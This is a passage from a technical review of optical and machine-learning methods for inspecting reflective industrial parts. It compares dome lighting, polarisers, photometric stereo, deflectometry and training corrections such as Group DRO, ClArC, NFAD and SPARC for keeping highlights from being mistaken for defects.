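where reflectance is the fraction of the light that the surface reflects like a mirror. The surface normal does not appear in the formula. If the dome has a grey level of 200 and the chrome reflects 60% of the light, the handle has a level of 120 on flat and curved areas alike. In effect the highlight covers the whole surface, so it has no edges that a network could score as a scratch.

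The picture now maps reflectance. A stain that absorbs half the light appears at a level of 60, but a shallow dent stays at 120 because it reflects a different spot on the same white dome. A scratch shows only if its walls are rough or steep enough to lose light. Dome lighting therefore suits stains, printing and missing plating, but a factory that also has to find dents needs a second kind of light.

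A dome cannot light the steepest parts of a curved surface evenly. Where the surface tilts by more than 45°, it reflects the line of sight more than 90° away from the camera, under the rim of the dome and towards the conveyor. On a cylinder with a radius of 20 mm, this leaves a strip 6 mm wide along each side that reflects the surroundings. The camera hole in the dome also appears as a dark spot in the reflection. A hole 20 mm wide and 150 mm away spans 0.13 radians, so the earlier formula for highlight width gives a spot about 1.3 mm wide on the same cylinder, the size of a small pit. A half-mirror that sends light down through the hole can fill in the spot.

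### Crossed polarisers

A polariser is a filter that passes only light vibrating in one direction. Engineers put one polariser over the lamp and another, turned by 90°, over the lens. When light strikes a smooth surface nearly head-on, the mirror-like reflection keeps vibrating in the same direction, so the polariser on the lens blocks the highlight.

Paint and plastic still look normal through the filter on the lens, except that they lose their gloss. Their top surface reflects only about 4% of the light. The rest enters the material, scatters many times among the pigment particles and comes out vibrating in random directions, so half of it passes through the filter and the part keeps its colour in the picture.

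Bare metal has no coloured layer for light to enter, so nearly all the light it returns is reflected from the surface, and the filter blocks that along with the highlight. The remaining light has mostly bounced several times between grooves or rough spots. The image is therefore dark, and a longer exposure brightens it but also brightens any highlight that leaks through the filter.

The filter normally lets some of the highlight through. At a slanting angle, a surface reflects one direction of vibration more strongly than the other, which can rotate the vibration of the reflected light. Metals also delay one direction of vibration relative to the other, so no position of a simple polariser blocks the light completely. If the vibration rotates by 10°, the filter passes sin² 10°, or 3%, of the highlight. Under the 10°-wide lamp from the earlier example, a highlight on glossy white paint is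 7.6 times as bright as the paint around it, and with 3% leakage the ratio falls to 1.4. A highlight on chrome next to the same paint is about 100 times as bright as the paint, and the same leakage leaves it 6 times as bright. On a curved part, the highlight may vanish from the flat areas but remain on the edges.

Crossed polarisers hide dents, dull patches and scratches in clear varnish, because these defects are visible mainly as changes in the gloss. The filters also pass at most a quarter of the scattered light, so the exposure has to be at least four times as long or the lamp at least four times as bright.

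Polarised light can in principle measure the surface as well as remove its gloss, because the change in the light's vibration on reflection depends on the angle of the surface. Burke and colleagues tried this in 2013 with polarised light from computer screens, but found the changes very hard to measure accurately enough. *Physics-informed Active Polarimetric 3D Imaging for Specular Surfaces* (2026) uses the same idea to measure the shape of mirror-like objects.

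### Photometric stereo

Engineers can also keep the camera and the part still and switch on several lamps in turn. Photometric stereo calculates the surface normal at each pixel from the way its brightness changes. The classic version, which *FNIN* (2025) uses to prepare data for a network that turns slopes into a surface, assumes purely diffuse reflection:

brightness = ρ × (n · l)

Here ρ is the albedo multiplied by the lamp's strength, and l and n are unit vectors for the lamp direction and the surface normal. The unknowns are ρ and the two angles that fix n, so three lamps give enough equations.

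Suppose the lamps stand to the east, west and north of the part, each 37° from the vertical. Their directions are (0.6, 0, 0.8), (−0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). With g = ρn, readings of 92, 68 and 80 give

0.6 gₓ + 0.8 g_z = 92

−0.6 gₓ + 0.8 g_z = 68

0.6 g_y + 0.8 g_z = 80

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives gₓ = 20, adding them gives g_z = 100, and the third then gives g_y = 0. The length of g, which equals ρ, is 102, and the surface tilts 11° to the east. A stain that absorbs half the light would change the readings to 46, 34 and 40. The calculated tilt would stay the same and ρ would fall to 51, which resolves the earlier ambiguity between a stain and a tilt.

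Extra lamps reveal highlights, which violate the assumption of diffuse reflection. A fourth lamp to the south should read 80, because the readings from two opposite lamps must add up to 160. If it reads 250, something other than diffuse reflection reached the camera. With four lamps, software cannot tell which reading is wrong, because any three readings fit some surface exactly. With five lamps, if only one reading is bad, only one set of four will agree, provided that no three lamps lie in one plane with the point on the part. Software can then discard the fifth reading, whether a highlight or a shadow caused the error.

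*Real-IAD D3* (2025), a dataset of 20 industrial products with 69 groups of defects, calculates its surface normals from four lamps. By the argument above, four lamps are enough to detect a highlight, but arithmetic alone can't identify which reading it affected. Software can still guess that the brightest reading is the wrong one.

The formula depends on diffuse reflection, and chrome has almost none, so nearly every useful reading is an outlier. For glossy stainless steel, Cao, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Photometric-Stereo-Based Defect Detection System for Metal Parts*, replaced the formula with a neural network that estimates normals from 18 pictures. The lamps sat on a rectangular frame around the camera, at the end of a robot arm. A second network searched the resulting map of normals for defects. The error in the normals rose quickly when fewer than 18 lamps were used, while the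 calculation time grew in proportion to the number of pictures.

They made dents, scratches and abrasions on steel hemispheres and cones and collected 2,017 defective samples. Their example pictures show the system finding defects that highlights or shadows had obscured. It marked some defects only partly, which they attribute to information lost in estimating the normals. They measured detection by how well predicted boxes matched the labelled ones, so the results do not show what share of good parts a station would reject. A map of normals also does not show flat stains, so the second network would need the albedo as well to find them.

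For some products, ignoring stains is useful. *Automatic Surface Inspection in Steel Products* (Appio, Ardesi and Lugnan, 2018) describes a system that photographs rolled steel bars under light from two angles and looks for differences in relief. A stain dims both pictures by the same factor, for example from 80 to 40 in each, while a bump might give 110 in one and 50 in the other. The bars can travel at 100 m/s, or 100 mm in a millisecond, so the system has to take both pictures at once. Appio and colleagues, who work for the manufacturer, report that it finds holes and bumps as small as 0.3 × 0.3 mm, but they publish no rates of false rejects or missed defects.

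### The median of several pictures

There is a simpler way to use several lamps if the factory does not need the shape of the surface. Software can sort the readings for each pixel and keep the middle one, the median. These are the results for three pixels under five lamps:

| What the pixel shows | Readings | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound metal with a highlight | 80, 82, 250, 79, 81 | 114 | 81 |
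| Stain with a highlight | 40, 41, 250, 39, 42 | 82 | 41 |
| Shallow dent visible under one lamp | 80, 81, 82, 200, 79 | 104 | 81 |

The median removes the highlight from the sound metal but keeps the stain, which darkens the pixel under every lamp. In the mean, the stain under a highlight would have looked like ordinary metal. But the dent, like the highlight, brightens the pixel under only one lamp, so the median removes both as outliers.

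The median removes highlights from a pixel as long as fewer than half of its readings contain one. With five lamps, two bright readings don't stop this from working, but three do. For example, the median of 80, 250, 250, 250 and 81 is 250. On a tightly curved part, the lamps' highlights fall on different strips, so few pixels have more than one bright reading. On a flat, slightly rough plate under lamps placed close together, several highlights may fall on the same pixel.

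The readings that the median discards can still reveal dents. Subtracting the median from the highest reading gives 169 for the highlight and 119 for the dent, so the resulting image shows the dent along with all the highlights. A program given the shape of the part can ignore bright spots where highlights are expected and check the rest. The median image alone is suitable only for defects that change the colour or reflectance of the surface.

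Taking the median of the pictures before inspection removes a highlight from the network's input. Averaging the network's scores afterwards just lowers the high score the highlight has already received, and it brought only a small gain on M2AD.

### Deflectometry

Deflectometry measures a surface using its reflections, which are a nuisance under an ordinary lamp. A screen displays a pattern of stripes, and a camera photographs their reflection in the part. The whole visible surface has to reflect the screen. A dent bends the reflected stripes, and the slope of the surface is calculated from how far they shift.

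To measure the shift accurately, the screen shows stripes whose brightness rises and falls smoothly, and then moves them sideways in steps. Suppose the stripes repeat every 20 mm and the system takes four pictures, moving the pattern by a quarter of that distance each time. If I₁ to I₄ are the four readings at one pixel, then

tan φ = (I₄ − I₂)/(I₁ − I₃)

position on the screen = 20 mm × φ/360°

The signs of the two differences determine which possible angle φ is correct. The position is the point on the screen whose reflection appears at the pixel.

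| Surface at the pixel | I₁ | I₂ | I₃ | I₄ | Average | Position | Stripe contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 140 | 70 | 60 | 130 | 100 | 2 mm | 50 |
| Side of a dent | 60 | 130 | 140 | 70 | 100 | 12 mm | 50 |
| Stain | 70 | 35 | 30 | 65 | 50 | 2 mm | 25 |

The dent has the same average brightness as sound metal, so it would be invisible under an evenly lit screen. However, the point on the screen reflected there has moved by 10 mm. If the screen is 500 mm away, the doubling rule gives a tilt of 10/(2 × 500) = 0.01 radians, the steepest slope of the dent in the earlier example. The stain halves the contrast without moving the reflected point. One set of pictures therefore yields separate maps of relief and gloss.

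A shift of exactly 20 mm would look like no shift, because the pattern repeats. Systems usually resolve this ambiguity by repeating the measurement with stripes of another width. They also need horizontal and vertical stripes to measure slope in both directions. Taking four steps for each of the two widths and two directions requires 16 pictures. Software must then add up the slopes from point to point to get a surface profile, but many inspection systems skip this and search for defects in the slope map or in the curvature, which is the slope's rate of change.

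### Sensitivity and its price

Burke and colleagues report that a set-up smaller than a cubic metre can easily detect slopes of 0.0001 radians. For a parabolic dent 4 mm across, that corresponds to a depth of 0.0001 mm, a hundredth of the depth in the earlier example. Few customers would reject a part for such a dent. Burke and colleagues warn that when a surface is purely aesthetic, as on a car body, making a sensor more sensitive than any human observer only adds false rejects.

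Deflectometry removes false rejects caused by highlights, but it can introduce others caused by dust. It can detect defects smaller than a pixel, but at that size a speck of dust is indistinguishable from damage in the measurement. Burke and colleagues recommend a shower of ionised air, which removes both the particles and the static charge, and say the part starts to attract dust again after 10 to 20 seconds.

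Strong convex curvature is the hardest case because it shrinks the reflection of the screen, just as it shrinks that of a lamp. A screen that spans 60° covers only about 10 mm of the circumference of a cylinder with a radius of 20 mm, so one view measures a narrow strip. On an edge with a radius of 1 mm, the reflection of the same screen is half a millimetre wide. If the screen shows 40 stripes, each is 0.013 mm wide in the reflection, and a camera with pixels of 0.05 mm blurs them into an ordinary highlight from which it cannot measure the slope.

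Engineers can surround the part with screens, build a tunnel of light, or move a small screen around the part. If the part always arrives in the same position, they can also display a distorted pattern that looks regular when it reflects off a part without defects. None of these methods helps where light bounces twice between areas of the same part, as inside a funnel. Burke and colleagues know of no solution, even a partial one.

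A rough surface, such as a brushed or primed one, blurs the stripes, and visible light no longer gives a usable reflection above an average roughness of about 0.0001 to 0.0002 mm. These surfaces still reflect infrared light with a wavelength of about 0.01 mm like a mirror, but infrared measurements are coarser and need heated wires or similar patterns instead of a screen. The front and back of glass both reflect the stripes, but repeating the measurement with several stripe widths can separate the two reflections.

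### Neural networks on stripe images

Some systems feed the picture of the stripes directly to a network. Semitela, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Industrial Quality Control*, photographed the painted surfaces of water heaters and similar appliances with a camera mounted beside a 21-inch monitor. They displayed stripes on the monitor to find scratches and dents, and plain white to find spots of missing paint, most of them under half a millimetre wide. They needed the white light because a spot that falls in a dark stripe can go unnoticed.

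They started from ResNet-50, a network pretrained on everyday photographs. On test images it was about 95% accurate for scratches and 99% for missing paint. A small network without pretraining reached only 75% on scratches. For dents, accuracy rose from 98% to 100% when they increased the number of stripes from 20 to 40.

These figures may be optimistic. The researchers had few painted samples, so they cut each photograph into four overlapping pieces and made rotated, stretched and flipped copies to reach 500 images per type of defect. They set aside 20% of the images for testing. Unless they put all versions of each photograph in the same set, the network was tested on near-copies of its training images. The accuracy figure also counts false rejects and missed defects together.

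The system passes a surface only if it looks sound in both the stripe picture and the white picture. This rule catches more kinds of defect, but the false alarms from the two networks add up. If each network independently flagged 2% of good surfaces by mistake, the station would reject about 4% of them.

Semitela and colleagues describe a related system by Guan and colleagues that gives one network both the stripes and a map of their contrast. It classified almost all its categories, including dirt, fingerprints, hairs, scratches and dents, with 97% accuracy, and did better than with either input alone. This fits the table above, in which a stain changes the stripes' contrast and a dent changes their position.

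The stripes are regular enough that simpler software may be enough. Pya Arnqvist, Ngendangenzwa and colleagues (2019), in *Effective degrees of freedom for surface finish defect detection and classification*, inspected painted truck cabs at a Volvo plant in Umeå, Sweden. They fitted a smooth curve to the brightness along each row of pixels and recorded how wiggly the curve had to be. Sound paint gives an even wave, while a crater or a grain of dirt adds bends in the rows that cross it. They then gave each small patch the class of the labelled examples closest to it, and reported an error rate close to zero. The method first evens out differences in paint brightness and then measures departures from a known wave, so it has less opportunity than a network to learn an accidental feature of the training pictures.

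Burke and colleagues left neural networks out of most of their review because nobody had shown how well a network trained on one set-up and product works on others. Changing the screen distance or stripe width alters every stripe in the picture, so such a network could also be less accurate when the lighting changes.

### Several exposures

Taking the same picture with different exposure times corrects saturation but does not remove the highlight. In the earlier example, sound metal inside the highlight should have had a level of 10,000 and a scratch there should have had a level of 5,000, but the camera recorded both as 255. With an exposure one-fiftieth as long, the camera records them as 200 and 100. Software then combines the two pictures, using the long exposure wherever its level is below 255 and the short exposure, multiplied by 50, elsewhere.

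The combined picture must fit the range the network accepts. Dividing all values by 40 would darken the white area beside the highlight as much as a short exposure does. Software can store the logarithm of each value instead. If 10,000 becomes 255, the scratch becomes 236 and the white area 128, so both the scratch and the details of the white area stay visible.

Multiple exposures hide very little, provided the part does not move between them. On a conveyor, a small shift between the two pictures creates a false edge around every highlight. Multiple exposures also don't help an anomaly detector that rejects a part because its highlight is in an unfamiliar place, since the highlight is recorded correctly but remains in the image.

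### Removing highlights in software

Software can also try to remove the highlight from a single picture. This is possible on coloured plastic because light scattered inside the material has the colour of the plastic, while the surface reflection has the colour of the lamp. Suppose red plastic has red, green and blue values of 100, 20 and 20, and the reflection of a white lamp adds 80 to each, giving 180, 100 and 100. The difference between red and green is still 80. If this plastic is known to have always five times as much red as green, its own red and green values must be 100 and 20, and the remaining 80 in each channel is the highlight.

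The method fails on the parts that cause the most trouble. Grey metal under white light has nearly equal red, green and blue values with or without a highlight, so colour does not help identify the highlight. Where the sensor saturates, all three values are 255, and software cannot recover the original differences between them.

Some programs fill the saturated area with a plausible guess based on its surroundings. A program trained on defect-free surfaces will tend to fill it with defect-free surface, which prevents the false reject but also hides any scratch under the highlight. If highlights cover 5% of the surface and small pits are spread evenly over it, filling the highlights would hide roughly one pit in twenty. The program can also erase real white marks, as *UnReflectAnything* did with pale tissue and bright sky. It is safer to label saturated areas as uninspected and photograph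 them again under another lamp.

### Error rates on a simulated production line

Rito, Rocha and colleagues (2026) report false rejects and missed defects separately in *In-Line Defect Detection on Painted Surfaces in Motion Using Template Matching*. They looked for craters, small pits 1 to 3 mm wide, in the paint of water-heater covers moving at 3.2 m per minute on a simulated production line. They chose dark-field light over deflectometry because a production line has little room for the screen deflectometry needs, and its parts do not stop. Their camera took one picture lit from the left and one lit from the right.

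Rito and colleagues' software slides a small sample picture of a crater over the image and calculates the similarity at each position. Multiplying the corresponding pixel values and adding the products would give any bright area a high score. For a template with values of 10, 30 and 10, a crater with levels of 50, 70 and 50 would score 3,100, while a saturated highlight with a uniform level of 255 would score 12,750. The software therefore subtracts the average brightness and divides by the contrast. The crater then scores 1, the maximum, and the uniform highlight has no pattern left to match. A thin line with levels of 100, 255 and 100 would also score 1 in this one-dimensional example, so the correction does not exclude every reflection.

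A crater lit from the left looks like the mirror image of one lit from the right. The software compares each picture with both versions of the sample and multiplies the two best similarities. In one example, the similarities were 0.863 and 0.649. The fitted formula converts their product, 0.56, to a 95% probability of a crater. The system rejects a cover if either of its pictures reaches a probability of 50%.

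In a test on 23 covers, the system caught all nine with craters and wrongly rejected one of the other 14 (7%). With so few covers, the 95% confidence intervals for the missed-defect and false-reject rates both reach about 34%. Some of the covers had also been in the training set, although in different pictures. All 23 had some kind of surface defect, so the 14 "good" covers were merely free of craters. A trial on flawless covers would have been informative, since reflections of the room's lights were visible in the pictures. The classifier is a simple statistical formula, not a neural network, so these rates are better evidence about the lighting than about how a network would perform under it.

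### Cycle time and equipment

The line in that test moves 53 mm per second. The camera used an exposure of 15 milliseconds, during which a cover travels 0.8 mm. The table estimates what other methods would need on the same line if every exposure took 15 milliseconds and each change of lamp or pattern another 5:

| Method | Pictures per view | Time | Movement of the part | Main equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
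| Dome | 1 | 20 ms | 1 mm | a dome close around the part |
| Crossed polarisers | 1, with four times the exposure | 65 ms | 3 mm | two filters |
| Dark field from two sides | 2 | 40 ms | 2 mm | lamps on both sides and a trigger |
| Median of five lamps | 5 | 100 ms | 5 mm | five lamps and a controller |
| Deflectometry | 16 | 320 ms | 17 mm | a screen and calibration |
| Photometric stereo with 18 lamps | 18 | 360 ms | 19 mm | a lamp frame, often on a robot arm |

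Methods that compare pictures pixel by pixel need the part to move by no more than a fraction of a pixel between pictures, so the station has to stop the part, track it or use much shorter flashes. The estimate for deflectometry is optimistic because many screens take longer than 5 milliseconds to change the pattern. Using fewer stripe positions saves time but somewhat reduces accuracy. A system can also show three patterns at once in red, green and blue, which works best on colourless surfaces.

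Computation adds to the delay. Rito and colleagues' system needs up to ten seconds per cover on an ordinary laptop, during which the line advances 53 cm. Semitela and colleagues' network takes less than a second, but their software captured images every five seconds, and someone had to turn the appliance by hand to show all its sides.

Deflectometry also takes skilled labour. Burke and colleagues write that getting good data takes weeks of training and months or even years of experience. A part with a different shape usually needs a new arrangement, and if a flat part is about as far from the screen as from the camera, the screen has to be roughly twice as large as the part.

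A factory can save time by using a slow method only on parts that a fast camera has already rejected. In the earlier example, the camera rejected 1,188 of 100,000 handles a day. At ten seconds each, a deflectometry station would re-check them in 3.3 hours. It could return many of the 998 good handles among them to the line, but it would never check the ten defective handles that the camera had passed.

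## Training and adapting the network to ignore reflections

A factory that must keep its camera and lamp can still change the training images, how the network learns from them, or the features that an anomaly detector compares. These changes can correct a shortcut the network has learned or prepare it for highlights missing from its original training images, but they cannot help when an image lacks the information needed to distinguish a reflection from a defect.

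### Adding good parts with highlights

The classifier in the earlier example learned to reject every handle with a highlight because 900 of the 1,000 defective handles in its training set had a highlight, compared with 100 of the 1,000 good ones. If the engineers add 800 pictures of good handles with highlights, the training set will contain 900 good and 900 defective handles with highlights, so a handle with a highlight will be as likely to be good as defective. For a handle with a highlight and no scratch response, the probability of a defect then falls from 73% to 23%, and the classifier passes it.

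| Group | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|
| Good, highlight | 100% rejected | 2% rejected |
| Good, no highlight | 2% rejected | 2% rejected |
| Defective, highlight | 0% passed | 30% passed |
| Defective, no highlight | 30% passed | 30% passed |

The network used to catch every defective handle with a highlight because it rejected every handle with a highlight. This shortcut hid the fact that its scratch feature responds to only 70% of the defects, so the new missed defects do not mean that the network has become worse at recognising scratches.

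The absence of a highlight still counts as evidence that a handle is good, because 900 good handles and only 100 defective ones lack it. Equalizing these counts takes 800 more pictures of defective handles without a highlight. Defective handles are scarce, but the engineers can move the lamp and photograph the ones they have again. If they photograph every part under the same set of lamp positions, good and defective parts will have a similar mix of lighting.

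A shallow dent can vanish from the picture when the lamp moves. If that picture is still labelled "defective", it trains the network to reject plain metal. Engineers should leave out the views in which an inspector cannot find the dent, or give the network all the views of a part together.

Pictures of good parts that the network rejected in production are also useful, because these are the good parts that are hardest for it to classify. When an operator at the re-check table keeps finding the same streak on sound handles, those pictures can go into the training set as good parts, or into an anomaly detector's memory bank. But the operator sees only rejected parts, so the pictures include no defects that the network missed, and retraining on them alone tends to make the network pass more defective parts.

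If the operator at the table wrongly clears 5% of the 190 defective handles that reach the bin each day in the earlier example, nine or ten a day enter the training set labeled as good. A classifier that averages over thousands of images may tolerate these errors, but a memory bank may not, because one stored scratch is enough to lower the anomaly score of similar scratches. A second inspector can check the images before they are added.

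### Brightness changes and moved lamps

Engineers often use augmentation, which adds altered copies of images to the training set. The usual alterations include random changes in brightness, but these do not change a highlight's position or width. For example, if a row of pixels across a highlight has levels of 100, 255 and 100, multiplying them by 0.7 gives 70, 178 and 70.

Shifting or rotating the whole picture does not solve this either, because the highlight and the part move together:

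| Change to the training images | Effect on the highlight |
|---|---|
| Multiply the brightness | dimmer or brighter, in the same place |
| Shift, rotate or flip the picture | moves in the picture, but not across the metal |
| Add photographs under other lamps | moves across the metal, to the positions photographed |
| Render the part with a virtual lamp | moves across the metal, to any position |

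Photographs taken under separate lamps can be mixed to make more training images. If the sensor's readings are proportional to the light and no pixel is saturated, a picture with two lamps on equals the sum of the pictures with each lamp on alone, once stray light has been subtracted. Five photographs, one per lamp, therefore yield any mixture of the five lamps. But a mixture cannot produce a highlight between two lamp positions. Averaging pictures taken with the lamp at 0° and at 20° gives two half-bright streaks, whereas a lamp at 10° would give one bright streak between them.

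Physically based rendering fills these gaps. A program calculates how light travels from a virtual lamp to a model of the part, then to a virtual camera, so the highlight moves, bends and widens according to the laws of optics. SYNOSIS, Fulir and colleagues' pipeline for aluminium surfaces, builds the model at the three scales described earlier. If the model's roughness is wrong, the highlights will be too wide or too narrow, and the network will learn the wrong range of harmless reflections.

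Rendering also avoids the labelling error described earlier, in which the outline of a dent follows its reflections. The shape of the surface is an input to the renderer, so it can give the same outline to fifty pictures of one dent, each with the lamp in a different position. Training on these pictures encourages the network to use the features they share.

Mao and colleagues' experiments on aluminium plates suggest that rendered images can replace real ones in training. Their detector found 82.6% of the scratched area on real plates after training on clean rendered plates, and 80.5% after training on clean real ones. But all the real test images had the same lighting, so the experiments did not test whether training on images rendered with the lamp moved prevents false rejects when a real lamp moves.

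### Minimising the loss of the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images, where the loss of one image is −ln(probability given to the correct label). Groups with few images hardly affect that average. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) instead minimises

worst-group loss = max over groups g of (average loss over the images in g)

For the handles, the groups are the four combinations of good or defective with highlight or no highlight. This table compares the original classifier, which uses highlights and scratches, with one that uses only scratches. The training set is the original one, before the engineers added any pictures:

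| Group | Images | Loss, highlights and scratches | Loss, scratches only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, highlight | 100 | 1.41 | 0.33 |
| Good, no highlight | 900 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Defective, highlight | 900 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Defective, no highlight | 100 | 1.18 | 0.45 |
| Average over all images | 2,000 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| Worst group | | 1.41 | 0.45 |

Ordinary training selects the classifier that uses highlights because its average loss is half that of the classifier that uses only scratches, which group DRO selects instead. On images like those in the training set, switching to the scratch-only classifier reduces false rejects from 11.8% to 2% of good handles but raises missed defects from 3% to 30%. As with the added pictures, the factory would not want to use the network until it has a better scratch feature.

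In practice, the algorithm trains on all groups at once and gives more weight to those whose loss has been high. A large network can still memorise the hundred good handles with highlights. Their training loss then falls to nearly zero, but the network misclassifies new good handles with highlights as before.

### Retraining the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) assumes that a network that relies on a shortcut has usually also learned the right features but gives them too little weight. It freezes every layer except the last, which combines the features into a prediction, and retrains that layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from every group. This takes little computation.

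The smallest group limits the size of the balanced set. If a factory has only 100 images of good handles with highlights and 100 of defective handles without them, the set can hold at most 400 images, 100 from each of the four groups. Retraining works better on images that were not in the original training set, and a factory that held back a fifth of its images would have only 20 per group, or 80 in all. Twenty handles may not represent the range of highlights on the line. Retraining the last layer also achieves little if the earlier layers never learned to recognise a faint scratch, which can happen when highlights were enough to classify most of the training images.

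### Penalising the wrong evidence

Engineers can also penalise the network for using evidence in the wrong place. A method called Right for the Right Reasons adds a term to the loss that grows when the attribution map is strong in regions that people have marked as irrelevant. A simple version is

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × sum over irrelevant pixels of (slope)²

where the slope measures how much the output changes when that pixel becomes slightly brighter, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the irrelevant region is everything outside the defect's outline, the network can still use a highlight inside a dent but pays for using one elsewhere. This suits dents well, provided that the outline includes all the distorted reflections around the dent. On good parts, somebody has to mark the highlights. The slope describes only small changes, however, and a network can rely on a highlight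 so heavily that making it slightly brighter changes nothing.

Class artifact compensation (ClArC) works on the network's features, so it does not depend on the highlight's position. It first finds the direction in feature space that corresponds to highlights, for example by subtracting the average features of good handles without a highlight from those of good handles with one. If these averages are (1, 1) and (3, 1) respectively, the difference is (2, 0), and scaling it to length 1 gives the highlight direction (1, 0).

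One version, P-ClArC, replaces each image's value along the highlight direction with the average for handles without highlights, so a handle at (3, 1.4) moves to (1, 1.4). This can work without retraining, but it changes the features of every image, including those of defective parts, and it erases part of the defect if defects lie partly along the same direction. The other version, RR-ClArC, retrains the network with a penalty on changes in the output along the highlight direction, instead of editing the features. Engineers can apply the penalty to selected classes only.

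Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) uses a generator to make counterfactuals that change the network's prediction, and does not need a highlight direction. A person then decides whether each change was relevant. For example, the generator might add a bright streak to a good handle, causing the network to reject it. If an inspector judges that the altered handle is still good, the image is added to the training set with the label "good". If the streak looks like a real scratch, the new prediction is correct and the image is discarded. CFKD can therefore create groups that the factory never photographed, but an inspector cannot label a streak that looks as much like a scratch as a reflection.

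### A comparison of the corrections

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared Group DRO, last-layer retraining, both versions of ClArC and CFKD under deliberately hard conditions. There were few images, the shortcut was almost perfectly correlated with the label, and the validation images used to choose the settings had the same correlation. In one task, the network had to tell smiling faces from others, and a watermark was usually bolder on the smiling ones.

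CFKD improved performance on new data most consistently. CFKD and the ClArC versions, which use explanations of the network's behaviour, generally did better than Group DRO and last-layer retraining. Bender helped develop CFKD, so an independent test would be valuable. Delzer and Bender point out that earlier independent comparisons, which did not include CFKD or RR-ClArC, sometimes found ordinary training as good as the leading corrections.

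The methods need different labels:

| Method | What it changes | Labels it needs beyond good or defective |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | the training loss | highlight or no highlight, for all training and validation images |
| Last-layer retraining | the last layer | highlight or no highlight, for a balanced set |
| Attribution penalty | the training loss | outlines of the relevant or irrelevant regions |
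| P-ClArC | the features | highlight or no highlight, for examples within one class |
| RR-ClArC | the training loss | highlight or no highlight, for examples within one class |
| CFKD | the training images | a person's verdict on each generated image |

When nobody has labelled the shortcut, software can cluster the attribution maps and treat each cluster as a group. Delzer and Bender tried this with spectral relevance analysis, which worked poorly when the features were complex or one group was very small. Labelling is easier in a factory because the lamp and camera are fixed. A program can predict where highlights should appear and label most images automatically, so people need to check only the doubtful ones.

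Choosing the settings is harder. If the validation set has only five good handles with highlights, one false reject changes that group's measured error rate by 20 percentage points, so the value of λ that looks best depends largely on chance. Photographing another hundred good handles with highlights for validation may help more than switching to a better correction.

The watermark in the smiling-face images is in a corner and unrelated to the mouth, so a network can ignore it completely and still detect the smile. A dent in chrome and its highlight are in the same place, so success with watermarks is weak evidence that the same methods would preserve dent detection.

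### NFAD: removing directions that change with the lighting

Most of these corrections need labelled defects, which an anomaly detector does not have. Cao, Nghiem and colleagues (2026) developed nuisance-filtered anomaly detection (NFAD), which uses only images of good parts. It is a distillation method in which the residual r is the difference between the teacher's and the student's features at a patch.

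To find out how the imaging conditions affect the features, NFAD alters each good image in software and records how far the features at each patch move. The part is the same before and after, so the movement comes from the alteration. NFAD keeps the 16 directions with the most movement for changes in lighting and another 16 for changes in the background, out of 768 dimensions. These 32 directions form the columns of a matrix V, and NFAD removes them from the residual:

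r′ = r − V Vᵀ r

The product Vᵀ r measures how much of the residual lies along each direction, multiplying by V turns those amounts back into a vector, and the subtraction removes that vector.

An invented example with two features and one nuisance direction, (1, 0), shows both the benefit and the risk:

| Patch | Residual | Length before | Residual after | Length after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlight | (3, 0.2) | 3.01 | (0, 0.2) | 0.20 |
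| Scratch | (1, 2) | 2.24 | (0, 2) | 2.00 |
| Dent | (5, 0.2) | 5.00 | (0, 0.2) | 0.20 |

Before the projection, the highlight outscores the scratch. Afterwards, a threshold of 1 passes the highlight and catches the scratch. But the dent, which used to be the easiest to find, now scores the same as the highlight. (NFAD's real score compares the directions of the two networks' projected features, but the projection has the same effect of discarding whatever lies along V.)

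On the aero-engine blades of AeBAD, the projection raised the AUROC from 86.7% to 91.0%, a gain much larger than the variation between repeated training runs. The gain is an average over four conditions: changed lighting, changed background, changed viewpoint, and one that matches the training images. Under changed lighting alone, the full system reached 91.7%, but there is no figure without the projection to compare it with.

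NFAD raised AUROC under ordinary conditions, from 98.3% to 99.0% on MVTec AD and from 98.2% to 98.9% on VisA, a dataset of 12 products photographed under steady conditions. Some other detectors still score slightly higher on MVTec AD. Applying the projection to PatchCore on the blades raised its AUROC only from 68.5% to 70.0% and made its defect maps slightly worse. With four times as many directions, PatchCore's AUROC fell below its original value.

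One reason to doubt that these gains would carry over to moving highlights is that none of the alterations moves a highlight. They change brightness, contrast, gamma and colour temperature and add gradual shading across the image, so V mainly contains directions that describe an overall change in the light. Engineers could replace the altered copies with photographs of the same good part under two lamp positions and leave the rest of the calculation unchanged, but Cao and colleagues did not test this.

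The other reason concerns the map that shows where the defect is. To protect small defects, NFAD leaves alone the quarter of the directions that vary most locally, and it weakens the remaining correction when the residual is concentrated in a few patches. It measures the spread of the residual as

spread = (sum of e)² / (P × sum of e²)

where e is the residual's size at each of P patches. The value is 1 if all patches have the same residual. If the residual is confined to 4 of 196 patches, it is 0.02. Suppose a typical good training image has a spread of 0.4. The correction then runs at 0.02/0.4, or 5% of its full strength. This works if lighting affects the whole image and defects affect small areas. A highlight also affects a small area, so the safeguard would protect it along with the scratch. The score that decides whether to reject the part uses the full projection and is unaffected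 by this safeguard.

### SPARC: calibrating with a few good parts

Han, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, use up to eight photographs of verified good parts taken under the new conditions. SPARC handles each position in the image separately. It averages the features of the eight pictures at that position to get a mean μ, finds the directions in which the pictures differ from the mean, and collects them in V. Eight pictures can differ in at most seven directions. It then corrects the feature f of each new picture:

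corrected f = f − V Vᵀ (f − μ)

Suppose two calibration pictures have features (1, 1) and (5, 1) at some position. Their mean is (3, 1), and they differ along (1, 0), so SPARC removes any deviation from the mean in that direction. A new good part at (8, 1.2) becomes (3, 1.2), only 0.2 from the mean, while a scratch at (4, 3) becomes (3, 3), which is still 2 away. For a detector that compares new parts with stored ones, SPARC corrects the stored features in the same way and rebuilds the memory bank, without retraining the network.

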